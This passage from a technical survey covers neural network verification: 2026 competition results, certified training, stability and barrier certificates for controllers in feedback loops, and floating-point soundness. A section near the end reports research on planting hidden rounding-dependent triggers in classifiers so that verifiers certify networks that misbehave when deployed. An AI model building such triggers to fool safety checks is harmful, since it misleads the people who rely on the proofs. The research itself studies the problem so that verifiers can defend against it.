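The tool closest to plain enumeration is nnenum, which descends from the path enumeration described earlier but now tries rough bounds before splitting sets exactly. Its total understates its performance, because it entered only 13 of the 24 benchmarks and ran without a GPU. On the 12 benchmarks where it settled at least one task, it settled 63% of the tasks, compared with 99% for α,β-CROWN. It settled every task on two of them, one of which involves predicting the remaining lifetime of aircraft parts. Kaulen and colleagues ranked nnenum sixth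 of seven tools in 2025.

### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning the AI wrote the program from their instructions. Vibecheck finished with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN (2,344.0) and ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6), and gave no wrong answers.

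The program combines most of the methods covered so far: star sets, zonotopes, integer programming, bound propagation with adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on a GPU. Wehbe and Bak suggest that only the GPU branch and bound may contain something new, so the result mainly shows how quickly an agent can now turn published methods into a competitive tool. It doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same, since Bak also developed nnenum and has worked on verification for years.

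### Why parameter count misleads

The table compares nine of the benchmarks. The last column shows how many tools settled more than three quarters of the tasks, although not every tool entered every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Tools above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 4 |
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 7 |
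| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 8 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 2 |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 10 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 9 |
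| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 2 |

Each extra parameter mostly adds one multiplication when a verifier propagates bounds, while unstable units force the verifier to split the problem into cases. A layer that connects 1,000 values to 1,000 units has a million weights but at most 1,000 unstable units, and it has none if the inputs vary so little that no unit switches. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero because the benchmark's designer packed separate computations into one large network.

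The VGGNet16 properties vary greatly in difficulty. Some allow only one of the 150,528 pixel values to change, so the input set is a line segment, and even enumerating the regions along it might be practical. Others allow all the values to change at once. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes the same network, so the largest network has not changed since then, but the input sets have grown. The 2022 properties changed at most about 95,000 values, and a fault in the program that read the property files ruled out changing all of them.

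Ladner and colleagues do not state how far each pixel value may move, which matters at least as much as how many values move. If the range is small enough, no unit switches on or off, and the whole input set lies in one linear region. The 18 proofs show that the tool can process a network of this size, but not that it can prove a useful degree of robustness.

MetaRoom's networks recognise objects in a room from a camera image. The properties cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera on a real robot would shake. Eight tools settled at least 90% of these tasks.

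LSNC-ReLU has the smallest network in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove any of its properties. The network combines a drone's controller, a model of the drone's motion and a Lyapunov function. This function is positive away from a resting point and must fall along every trajectory. Each property covers a ring-shaped set of states rather than a small box around one example. The function may also fall only slightly between steps, which leaves the verifier little margin. NNV found nine of the 12 counterexamples and PyRAT eight, but neither proved any of the 68 true properties.

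Proofs over large input sets have become routine for small networks with few inputs. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours on property 1 alone.

### Unstable units and narrow margins

One benchmark, Relusplitter, changes the number of unstable units while leaving the network's function alone. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more unstable units. For example, suppose a unit is always on and receives a sum z between 1 and 3. Its output is then z, which is also equal to

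2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

The two new units both switch at z = 2, so both are unstable. A verifier that treats the units separately now gets looser bounds, even though the function and the property are unchanged. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 tasks, PyRAT settled 94, and SuperSimple, which never splits, settled 52.

Margins affect the results partly through task selection. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. On those images the network favours the correct label by a comfortable margin, so the remaining tasks are harder than a random sample would be. Settling 80% of the CIFAR-100 tasks therefore does not mean that the tool would fail on 20% of all images. The α,β-CROWN team designed both benchmarks, and tool developers proposed many of the others.

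The 209 tasks that α,β-CROWN could not settle are concentrated in a few benchmarks. Of these, 77 involve small vision transformers and 113 come from four benchmarks of other image classifiers: CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and a set of networks trained to make proofs easier.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images. Certified training also computes bounds on the outputs over a small box around each image, often by interval arithmetic, and penalises the worst result those bounds allow. For the small network on the square, bounding the two units separately gives y ≤ 4, although the true maximum is 2. A penalty based on this bound would push the weights towards values that bring the bound closer to the true maximum, so a verifier would have less splitting to do.

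Ladner and colleagues describe six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a recent method of this kind. Three of them are wider versions of the other three. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove or disprove robustness on 10,000 test images. In the table, 2/255 means that every colour value can change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the label.

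| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

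Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had the highest timeout rate, at 14.33%. The timed-out checks alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

In the CIFAR-10 rows, training the standard network for changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 reduced its timeouts from 6.6% to 1.3%, even though the boxes to be checked were larger. But its accuracy fell from 84% to 57%, because a network whose quick bounds stay tight over a large box is more limited in how it can fit the images.

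The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, and these results don't show which is more robust. The wide network's true robust accuracy would be 74.6% if it is robust on every image that timed out, while the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

For the competition, the organisers took ten tasks from each network, 60 in total, and deliberately included hard ones, 18 of which had timed out at 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 tasks, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

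### Whether another tool would succeed

A task that one verifier cannot solve may be easy for another. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research. König used the default settings, as an ordinary user probably would, whereas competition teams can tune their tools to the benchmarks. Each task had a time limit of one hour. In the main experiment, every pixel value could change by up to 1.2% of its range, or about 3/255.

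The ranking of the tools depended on the images. On 2,500 tasks with handwritten digits and ReLU networks, β-CROWN settled 2,247, MN-BaB 2,103 and BaDNB 1,188. On 2,500 tasks with colour photographs, BaDNB settled 2,332, β-CROWN 1,828 and MN-BaB 1,639. Some of this difference reflects software compatibility rather than better algorithms, since BaDNB failed on many of the digit networks for technical reasons. At least one of the three tools settled 2,364 of the photograph tasks, but only 102 of these results were proofs and the rest were counterexamples.

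Combining tools helped even without extra computing time. Among the tools that run on CPUs, Neurify settled 915 photograph tasks and VeriNet settled 841 with a full hour each. Running both for half an hour each settled 963. On the digit tasks, nnenum settled 1,754, only 45 fewer than the best CPU tool. Most of nnenum's failures came from running out of memory, but raising the limit from 3 to 30 gigabytes hardly helped because it then ran out of time.

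GPU tools have a hardware advantage, so König also compared results at equal cost. A GPU machine cost about 47 times as much per hour, so König cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still settled 2,245 of the digit tasks, compared with 1,799 for the best non-GPU tool with the full hour.

König found less variety in the results of the 2022 competition, where β-CROWN outperformed the other GPU tools almost everywhere. But Marabou, which runs on CPUs, solved 36 tasks on convolutional networks that no other tool could.

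## What changes when the network runs in a feedback loop?

A controller network runs in a loop. It reads the state of a machine, such as an aircraft's position and speed, and outputs a command. The machine moves, and the network reads the new state. The properties in the earlier sections cover a single step of this loop, but requirements for a controller usually concern the whole trajectory. For example, an aircraft must never come too close to another, or a pendulum must settle upright.

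If the machine responds linearly to commands, each step is still affine on each region. Suppose the next state is P·x + Q·u, where x is the state and u the command. In region i the network computes u = K_i·x + c_i, so while x lies in region i

next x = A_i·x + b_i, where A_i = P + Q·K_i and b_i = Q·c_i

This is a switched affine system with one mode per region. A loop also has this form if a second ReLU network models the machine, because two ReLU networks in a row make one larger ReLU network.

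### Why checking each mode separately misleads

The simplest example has a single number as its state:

next x = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x)

The next state is 0.5·x when x is positive and −2·x when x is negative. A negative state therefore becomes positive after one step and then halves at every later step, so the system is stable. Starting from −1, for example, the states are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Checking each mode on its own would report a fault, because repeating x → −2·x forever would move the state further and further from zero, but the loop never applies that mode twice in a row.

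The opposite mistake is also possible. This loop remembers one earlier value, so its state is a pair of numbers:

next x = 0.3·ReLU(−x) − 1.5·ReLU(x) − 0.9·(previous x)

Either mode alone would bring every trajectory to zero, with oscillations that shrink by about 5% per step, but the two together do not. Starting from 1 and then −1, the loop produces −0.6, 1.08, −1.08, −0.648 and 1.1664, and the values grow by 8% every three steps without limit.

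A proof of stability has to take the switching into account. One way is to find a Lyapunov function, which has to fall along every trajectory. The distance from zero, |x|, does not work for the first example because it doubles whenever x is negative. Giving negative states a higher value fixes this:

V(x) = ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)

| Region | Next state | V now | V at the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
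| x > 0 | 0.5·x | x | 0.5·x |
| x < 0 | −2·x | −3·x | −2·x |

At each step, V falls by half in the first region and by a third in the second, so it shrinks to zero from any starting point, and x shrinks with it. Any weight above 2 on the negative side would work in place of 3.

Here V is a ReLU network, and so is its change over one step, V(next x) − V(x). An ordinary verifier can check whether this change is negative everywhere except at zero, because the condition concerns a single evaluation. The stability questions in the drone benchmark LSNC-ReLU take this form.

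### Looking several steps ahead

A more direct approach is to follow the states forward. Running a network for T steps gives the same result as stacking T copies of it, so any method for a single network also applies to a fixed number of steps. But each step can cut the existing regions into smaller ones. For example, the folded network with twenty layers is also a one-layer network run for twenty steps, because its layers are identical, and it has more than a million pieces.

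Growth is usually slower in practice. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units to imitate a van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. The network has 248 regions over one step and 33,946 over ten. That is more than a hundred times as many, but far fewer than the roughly 10^24 conceivable sequences of ten regions.

### What no algorithm can decide

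Checking a fixed number of steps cannot prove that something never happens. No algorithm can settle the question over unlimited time for every piecewise-linear map, because Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, showed that such maps can carry out any computation when applied repeatedly, even with only two state variables.

The usual way to build such a system is to store a computer's memory in the digits of the state variables. The leading digits determine which region the state lies in, so selecting the mode reads a symbol. Multiplying or dividing by a constant shifts the digits to move the reading position, and adding a constant writes a new symbol. The program stops when the state enters a particular region. No algorithm can therefore always tell whether a trajectory reaches a given region, because it would solve the halting problem,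 which is impossible. Koiran and colleagues needed more complicated maps to simulate a computer with a single state variable.

Stability is also undecidable in general. No algorithm can decide for every continuous piecewise affine system with three state variables whether all trajectories converge to the resting point. This result applies to ReLU networks because they can represent every continuous piecewise affine function. If the map may jump at the boundaries between regions, the question is undecidable with only two variables. An algorithm does exist for continuous maps of one variable, like the first example above.

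Limiting the number of steps makes it decidable whether one region can be reached from another, but the problem is NP-complete even with two variables. Limiting the precision of the numbers also makes reachability decidable, because the state can then take only finitely many values, but this version is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder.

These results rule out a single procedure that settles every system, but it is still possible to prove that some controllers are stable, as the table above shows for one loop. Such a proof needs a certificate, a set or function whose defining conditions involve only one step at a time. Checking a certificate is a finite problem, but the search for one may fail even when the system is safe.

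### Sets that trajectories cannot leave

The simplest certificate is an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters. If the set contains every starting state and no dangerous ones, the system will always be safe. The interval from 0 to 1 is invariant for the folded layer, so checking one layer was enough to bound all twenty.

Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the linear programs (LPs) they use for one evaluation of the network need little change for this purpose. If the machine is linear and the candidate set is defined by linear inequalities, solving one LP for each pair of region and inequality determines whether any state can leave the set.

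Vincent and Schwager use their list of regions to find such sets. They first look for resting points by solving x = A_i·x + b_i in each region and checking whether the solution lies inside that region. If it does and every eigenvalue of A_i has magnitude below 1, the resting point attracts nearby states. They then find a small polyhedron around it that trajectories cannot leave, and compute its preimage, which is the set of all states that enter the polyhedron in one step. Repeating this gives a growing region of attraction, a set of states that all converge to the resting point. The computation can stop after any number of repetitions because every intermediate set is a valid result.

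For the oscillator, the team avoided most of the enumeration. The signs of certain determinants showed that the learned map is continuous and reversible, so the preimage of a connected set is also connected. The search therefore only had to check regions bordering the part already found. It visited 2,735 of the 33,946 regions and took one minute instead of 16.

The largest example is the aircraft that taxis by camera. The loop combines three learned networks: one imitates the camera image, one chooses the rudder angle and one predicts the motion. It has three resting points, two of which are stable, so the simulated aircraft can settle at either of two positions depending on where it starts. After 51 backward steps, the two regions of attraction consisted of 13,805 polyhedra.

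They also studied a pendulum whose motor is too weak to hold it at every angle, and looked for the states from which the motor could keep it within bounds forever. A standard algorithm starts with all allowed states and repeatedly removes those from which every torque leads outside the remaining set. This may never finish in general, but here it stopped after 61 rounds and 10 hours, although the learned model has only 217 regions. The resulting set was a union of 958 polyhedra in three separate pieces. From the middle piece, the motor can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. From the other two, it can hold the pendulum to one side of the lowest point but cannot bring it back up.

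### Lyapunov functions with flat pieces

So far the linear regions have belonged to the controlled system, but Hyperlyve, a tool by Yarbrough and colleagues, enumerates the regions of the Lyapunov function V, which is a ReLU network. It keeps the exact nonlinear equations of motion. The controllers in their tests use the smooth function tanh and so have no linear regions.

Time is continuous in these systems, and the equation x′ = f(x) gives the speed and direction of motion at each state x. V has to meet three conditions on a chosen domain around the resting point, which is placed at the origin:

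1. V is zero at the origin.
2. V is positive everywhere else.
3. V falls along every trajectory, so ∇V·f(x) is negative away from the origin, where ∇V is the vector of V's slopes.

Checking the first condition takes one evaluation. To check the second, Hyperlyve evaluates V at the corners of every region. Since V is affine on each region, if it is positive at every corner other than the origin, it is positive everywhere in the regions other than the origin.

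This condition also requires the origin to be a corner, because V is affine inside each region and so could not rise in every direction from a point there. Hyperlyve ensures this by setting the first layer's biases to zero, which makes all of that layer's boundaries pass through the origin. Vincent and Schwager's tool RPM returned wrong results when many boundaries met at one point in this way.

In the third condition, ∇V is constant on each region, so only f varies. Hyperlyve first searches the region for a counterexample. If it finds none, it bounds ∇V·f(x) from above with an affine function on a box around the region, then uses LPs to account for the region's inequalities. If the bound is still too weak, it splits the box. On a facet between two regions, the slope of V depends on which region the trajectory enters, but a negative bound on both regions, including the facet, covers either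 case.

Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking the second condition and checking the third are both co-NP-complete. A wrong V can be refuted briefly by giving one state where it fails, but researchers don't expect every correct V to have a short proof. If the corners are known, the second condition is easy to check. The third can be hard to check even inside a single region, because maximising a quadratic function over a polyhedron is NP-hard.

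### Hyperlyve's stability experiments

The team compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two best tools in the 2026 verification competition. Each tool received the same correct Lyapunov functions and had to verify the second and third conditions, with a limit of one hour. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also had a data-centre GPU, which Hyperlyve does not use. Times are in seconds:

| System | States | ReLU units in V | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
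|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKP, small domain | 2 | 16 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| AKP, large domain | 2 | 32 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 16 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 42 | over an hour | over an hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 24 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 24 | 15.5 | over an hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 24 | 139.7 | over an hour | 3.2 |
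| Epidemic model | 6 | 24 | 21.8 | over an hour | 3.4 |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | 24 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.2 to 3.3 |

AKP is a pair of equations named after Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, who proved that it is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function valid on the whole plane. The Lorenz system can be chaotic, but with the parameters used here it settles to rest. In the epidemic models, each state variable is the level of infection in one part of a network.

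Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system, where V had about 11,000 regions, more than in any other example. Hyperlyve's times for the epidemic models hardly changed between three and ten states, which suggests that most of the three seconds is fixed overhead.

The other tools have a harder calculation because they bound V and the motion together over the whole domain, where both ∇V and f vary, and the error in one bound multiplies the error in the other. Within a single linear region of V, by contrast, ∇V is constant. This matters even more near the origin, where the speed of motion shrinks to zero and leaves almost no margin for loose bounds.

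Each region requires one check, which is feasible because the Lyapunov functions are so small. None has more than 48 units, and most have fewer than 300 regions. The controller adds no regions, however large it is, because Hyperlyve only has to bound it. The arm's controller, for example, has four layers of 64 units.

Enumeration also helps when V is wrong, as it usually is during training. Hyperlyve trains V on sampled states, checks it, adds the counterexamples to the samples and trains again. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, all three tools found a first counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve went on to find 221, in different regions, within 12 seconds. On a nearly correct candidate for the robot arm, it found the only region with a violation in 13 seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck timed out. Hyperlyve's full training and checking process took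 53 minutes on average for the arm, and between 6 and 77 seconds for the other systems. FOSSIL, an older tool that uses polynomial functions, was faster on the epidemic models with three and four states but timed out on those with eight or more.

The check excludes a box around the origin that extends 10^−6 in each direction. The motion stops at the origin, so V cannot fall there and an upper bound on its change is never negative. Rounding makes it impractical to exclude only that point. Competing tools exclude between 10^−4 and 0.1.

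There is a larger gap at the edge of the domain. Yarbrough and colleagues treat stability as proved throughout the domain, but V may fall everywhere in it while some trajectories leave. The AKP equations are

x1′ = −x1 + x1·x2 and x2′ = −x2

and the small domain is the square where both variables lie between −10 and 10. At (5, 10), x1 rises at a rate of 45 and soon exceeds 10. Nothing has been proved about V outside the square. A safe conclusion covers only the starting states in a level set of V, a set of the form V(x) ≤ k, that fits entirely inside the domain. Since V falls, trajectories cannot leave that set.

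### Barrier certificates

Safety is often a weaker requirement than stability. A barrier certificate proves safety using a function h that is positive on all starting states, negative on all unsafe states, and never goes from positive to negative along a trajectory. To check the last condition, a verifier only needs to examine the motion on the surface h = 0, so it can skip every linear region that this surface does not cross.

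*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for when h is a ReLU network. In each region where the surface forms a flat piece, h has constant slopes w, and the test requires w·f(x) to be at least zero on that piece. Trajectories stay on the safe side exactly when every region passes. An earlier exact test also had to consider every combination of regions that meet at a point, and n regions can form 2^n − 1 combinations.

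Their algorithm takes one point where h is positive and another where it is negative, then repeatedly halves the line segment between them until it finds a region that the surface crosses. It then follows the surface from region to region through shared facets, which finds the whole surface if it is connected. For linear motion, each region needs one LP. For nonlinear motion, the algorithm first looks for a violation and then calls dReal, a solver that can prove inequalities between nonlinear functions.

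Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained certificates for four systems and showed that 17 were correct and seven were wrong. The earlier method confirmed five of the 17 correct certificates and could not show that any certificate was wrong.

The running time rose steeply with the number of states. A 32-unit certificate for a system with two states took 4 seconds, while a 24-unit certificate for one with six states took more than eight and a half hours. A linear system with four states and a 48-unit certificate in two layers took over six hours. Each of its regions needed only an LP, so finding the regions probably took most of that time.

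### Choosing V so that part of the proof is automatic

Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, avoid one of Hyperlyve's checks by restricting the form of V. Tropical geometry is algebra in which taking a maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. Any ReLU network with one output is the difference of two "polynomials" in this algebra, which in ordinary notation are maxima of affine functions. The team uses

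V(x) = max(0, α1·x, α2·x, …) − max(β1·x, β2·x, …)

where each β is a combination of the α vectors with positive weights that add up to less than 1. Provided the α vectors span the space, the second maximum is then below the first everywhere except at the origin, so V is positive by construction. The function used earlier for the scalar loop, ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), has this form, since it equals max(0, x, −3·x).

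Only the decrease condition remains to be checked. The team models the motion with a ReLU network too, so the rate at which V changes is affine on each piece, and a mixed-integer program finds the maximum rate. If no choice of α and β makes this maximum negative, the search adds more terms and repeats. It can design a ReLU controller at the same time. Finding V and a controller together took 13 seconds for an inverted pendulum and under eight minutes for an epidemic model with eight states. Finding V alone took more than an hour for a ten-state model.

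These proofs apply to the fitted model of the motion, whose relative error was as high as 9.7% in the ten-state case. Even small errors can change whether the model is stable. The true epidemic equations were asymptotically stable at the origin, but the first models that Wayment and colleagues fitted to them often were not, and therefore had no Lyapunov function. The team fixed this by building the exact linear behaviour near the origin into the model.

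### Controllers over a limited time

The field also has an annual competition for networks in feedback loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks. Most of the requirements cover between 1 and 40 seconds of operation, and none covers unlimited time.

The tools do not enumerate linear regions. They enclose all possible states in a simple shape, bound the network's commands for that shape, bound where the machine could move before the next command, and repeat. Each enclosure includes some states that cannot occur, and the excess grows from step to step. If it grows too much, the tools split the starting set into boxes and treat each one separately. These are some of the results for three of the tools:

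| Benchmark | States | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
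| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training. The robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, much like certified training for image classifiers. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide.

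None of these controllers has more than a thousand units, and the tools settled essentially the same tasks as in 2025. Frequent commands also make the problem harder. A cart that balances a pole receives a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 in all. CORA succeeded on this task only with each starting range shrunk to 40% of its width.

Katz and colleagues left open whether following the ACAS Xu networks' advice keeps aircraft apart. One benchmark tests this for VerticalCAS, a related system in which nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the previous advice determines which network runs next. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it, and the two must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advice allows, Sasaki and colleagues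 report proofs of safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and violations for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, only the slowest descent is safe. The tools settled each case in less than half a second, but each analysis fixed the pilot's strategy in advance, so the proofs do not cover a pilot who varies the response.

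A proof also assumes a particular timing for the network's commands. Three tools proved that a single pendulum reaches its target range when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes the command changes continuously, and under that assumption it found a trajectory that misses the target.

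## Does the proof hold for the network that is deployed?

The proofs described so far are about a network that computes with real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function. The verifier is also a program, with its own rounding errors and bugs. A property that it reports as proved can therefore fail in the deployed network.

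### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits runs the small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), on inputs between −0.997 and 0.997. In exact arithmetic y never exceeds 1.994, so a verifier can prove that y is at most 1.995. For the input (0.997, 0.009), the computer does the following:

1. It adds the inputs to get 1.006, which it rounds to 1.01.
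2. It subtracts them to get 0.988, which needs no rounding.
3. It adds 1.01 and 0.988 to get 1.998, which it rounds to 2.00.

The exact output is 1.994, but the computed output is above the limit.

Real hardware keeps more digits, about seven in single precision (32 bits) and sixteen in double precision (64 bits), but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot store 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both, so the order of operations also matters.

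A unit in a large network may add up hundreds of products. The order of these additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes at once. The same network can therefore give different outputs for the same input on two machines, and sometimes on two runs.

### Networks built to exploit the gap

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also designed networks that misled an incomplete verifier. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors in the integer-programming solver that some verifiers use.

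Szász and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even if the verifier made no numerical errors. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network might produce. To show the difference, they added hidden triggers to a handwritten-digit classifier that switch it between normal and wrong labels. One trigger computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, and the result depends on the numerical precision. The altered network was 98.11% accurate in one precision and 0.11% accurate in the other. Another trigger depends on the order of addition. With PyTorch on a GPU, that network was 0.11% accurate when given one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when given ten at once.

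The team then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A practically sound verifier would not have declared the network robust on any of them.

| What the trigger responds to | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

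The hardest version adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number, then subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the huge number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would get 512 and miss the possible result of 0.

This trigger did not fire in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They still consider it a weakness in the verifiers, because it's very hard to list every order of operations that a complex system might use. The result matters most for networks from an untrusted supplier, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trigger. For most networks, rounding matters mainly when a property holds by a narrow margin.

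### Making the proof cover rounding

One remedy is to verify the deployed arithmetic. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic gives bounds that contain the deployed network's output if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. This requires a machine that always adds in the same order, and the proof applies only to that setup. Fixed-point arithmetic, which they mention as an alternative, stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step. Unless a number grows too large to store, additions are then exact and their order doesn't change the result.

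A verifier can also leave a margin for rounding. Jia and Rinard ask verifiers to model rounding either accurately or conservatively, and numerical analysis offers a conservative bound. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · 2^−24 · (the sum of their absolute values)

For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this is 0.006. For the trigger with 512 ones and 2^24 as the huge number, it is more than 1,000, so a verifier that widened its bounds by this amount would have to allow for a result of 0. But these allowances accumulate from layer to layer, and a Lyapunov function that barely falls near its resting point may leave no room for them.

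In the three-digit example, rounding can add at most 0.015 to y anywhere on the full square. The exact maximum there is 2, so the proof that y is at most 2.5 also holds for the rounded network. By contrast, the limit of 1.995 left a margin of only 0.001.

According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Szász and colleagues tested DeepPoly and DeepZ, whose developers make a similar claim, but not PyRAT. DeepPoly and DeepZ each missed two of the four triggers. Such a claim may mean only that the bounds contain the exact output.

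### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Verifiers also make mistakes about the real-number network. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The counts include cases where a tool reported a violation but did not supply a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. Most of the incorrect results from NeuralSAT (86) and nnenum (54) were on one benchmark, the sentence classifier safeNLP. NeuralSAT lost more points to penalties there than it earned from its 963 correct answers.

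When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it with a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, one tool could prove that y is at most 2 everywhere on the square, while another reported a violation at (1.00001, 0), which is just outside the square and gives y = 2.00002.

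Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the stated set. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claim of proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample is not penalised, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so an output very close to the limit could be judged differently in another environment.

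The rule cannot expose a false proof if no tool finds the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by planting counterexamples. It trains networks to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and robust, correct answers almost everywhere else, so a verifier usually has to attempt a proof. Its 206 hidden counterexamples, in 26 networks, revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

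In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench task had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues warned that any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version also includes true properties, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 tasks. α,β-CROWN's only error in 2026 was on this benchmark, which its team designed.

### What an enumerator can miss

A proof by enumeration also depends on a complete list of regions, and a facet-crossing search can miss a region because of a numerical error. By contrast, when a branch-and-bound verifier splits a unit into "on" and "off", the two cases cover every input, however the computer rounds.

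Yarbrough and colleagues don't explain in detail why RPM fails on their Lyapunov networks, where many boundaries meet at the origin. A likely cause is RPM's test for redundant inequalities. When all the boundaries pass through one point, every redundant inequality holds with equality there, so a tiny rounding error can change the test's result.

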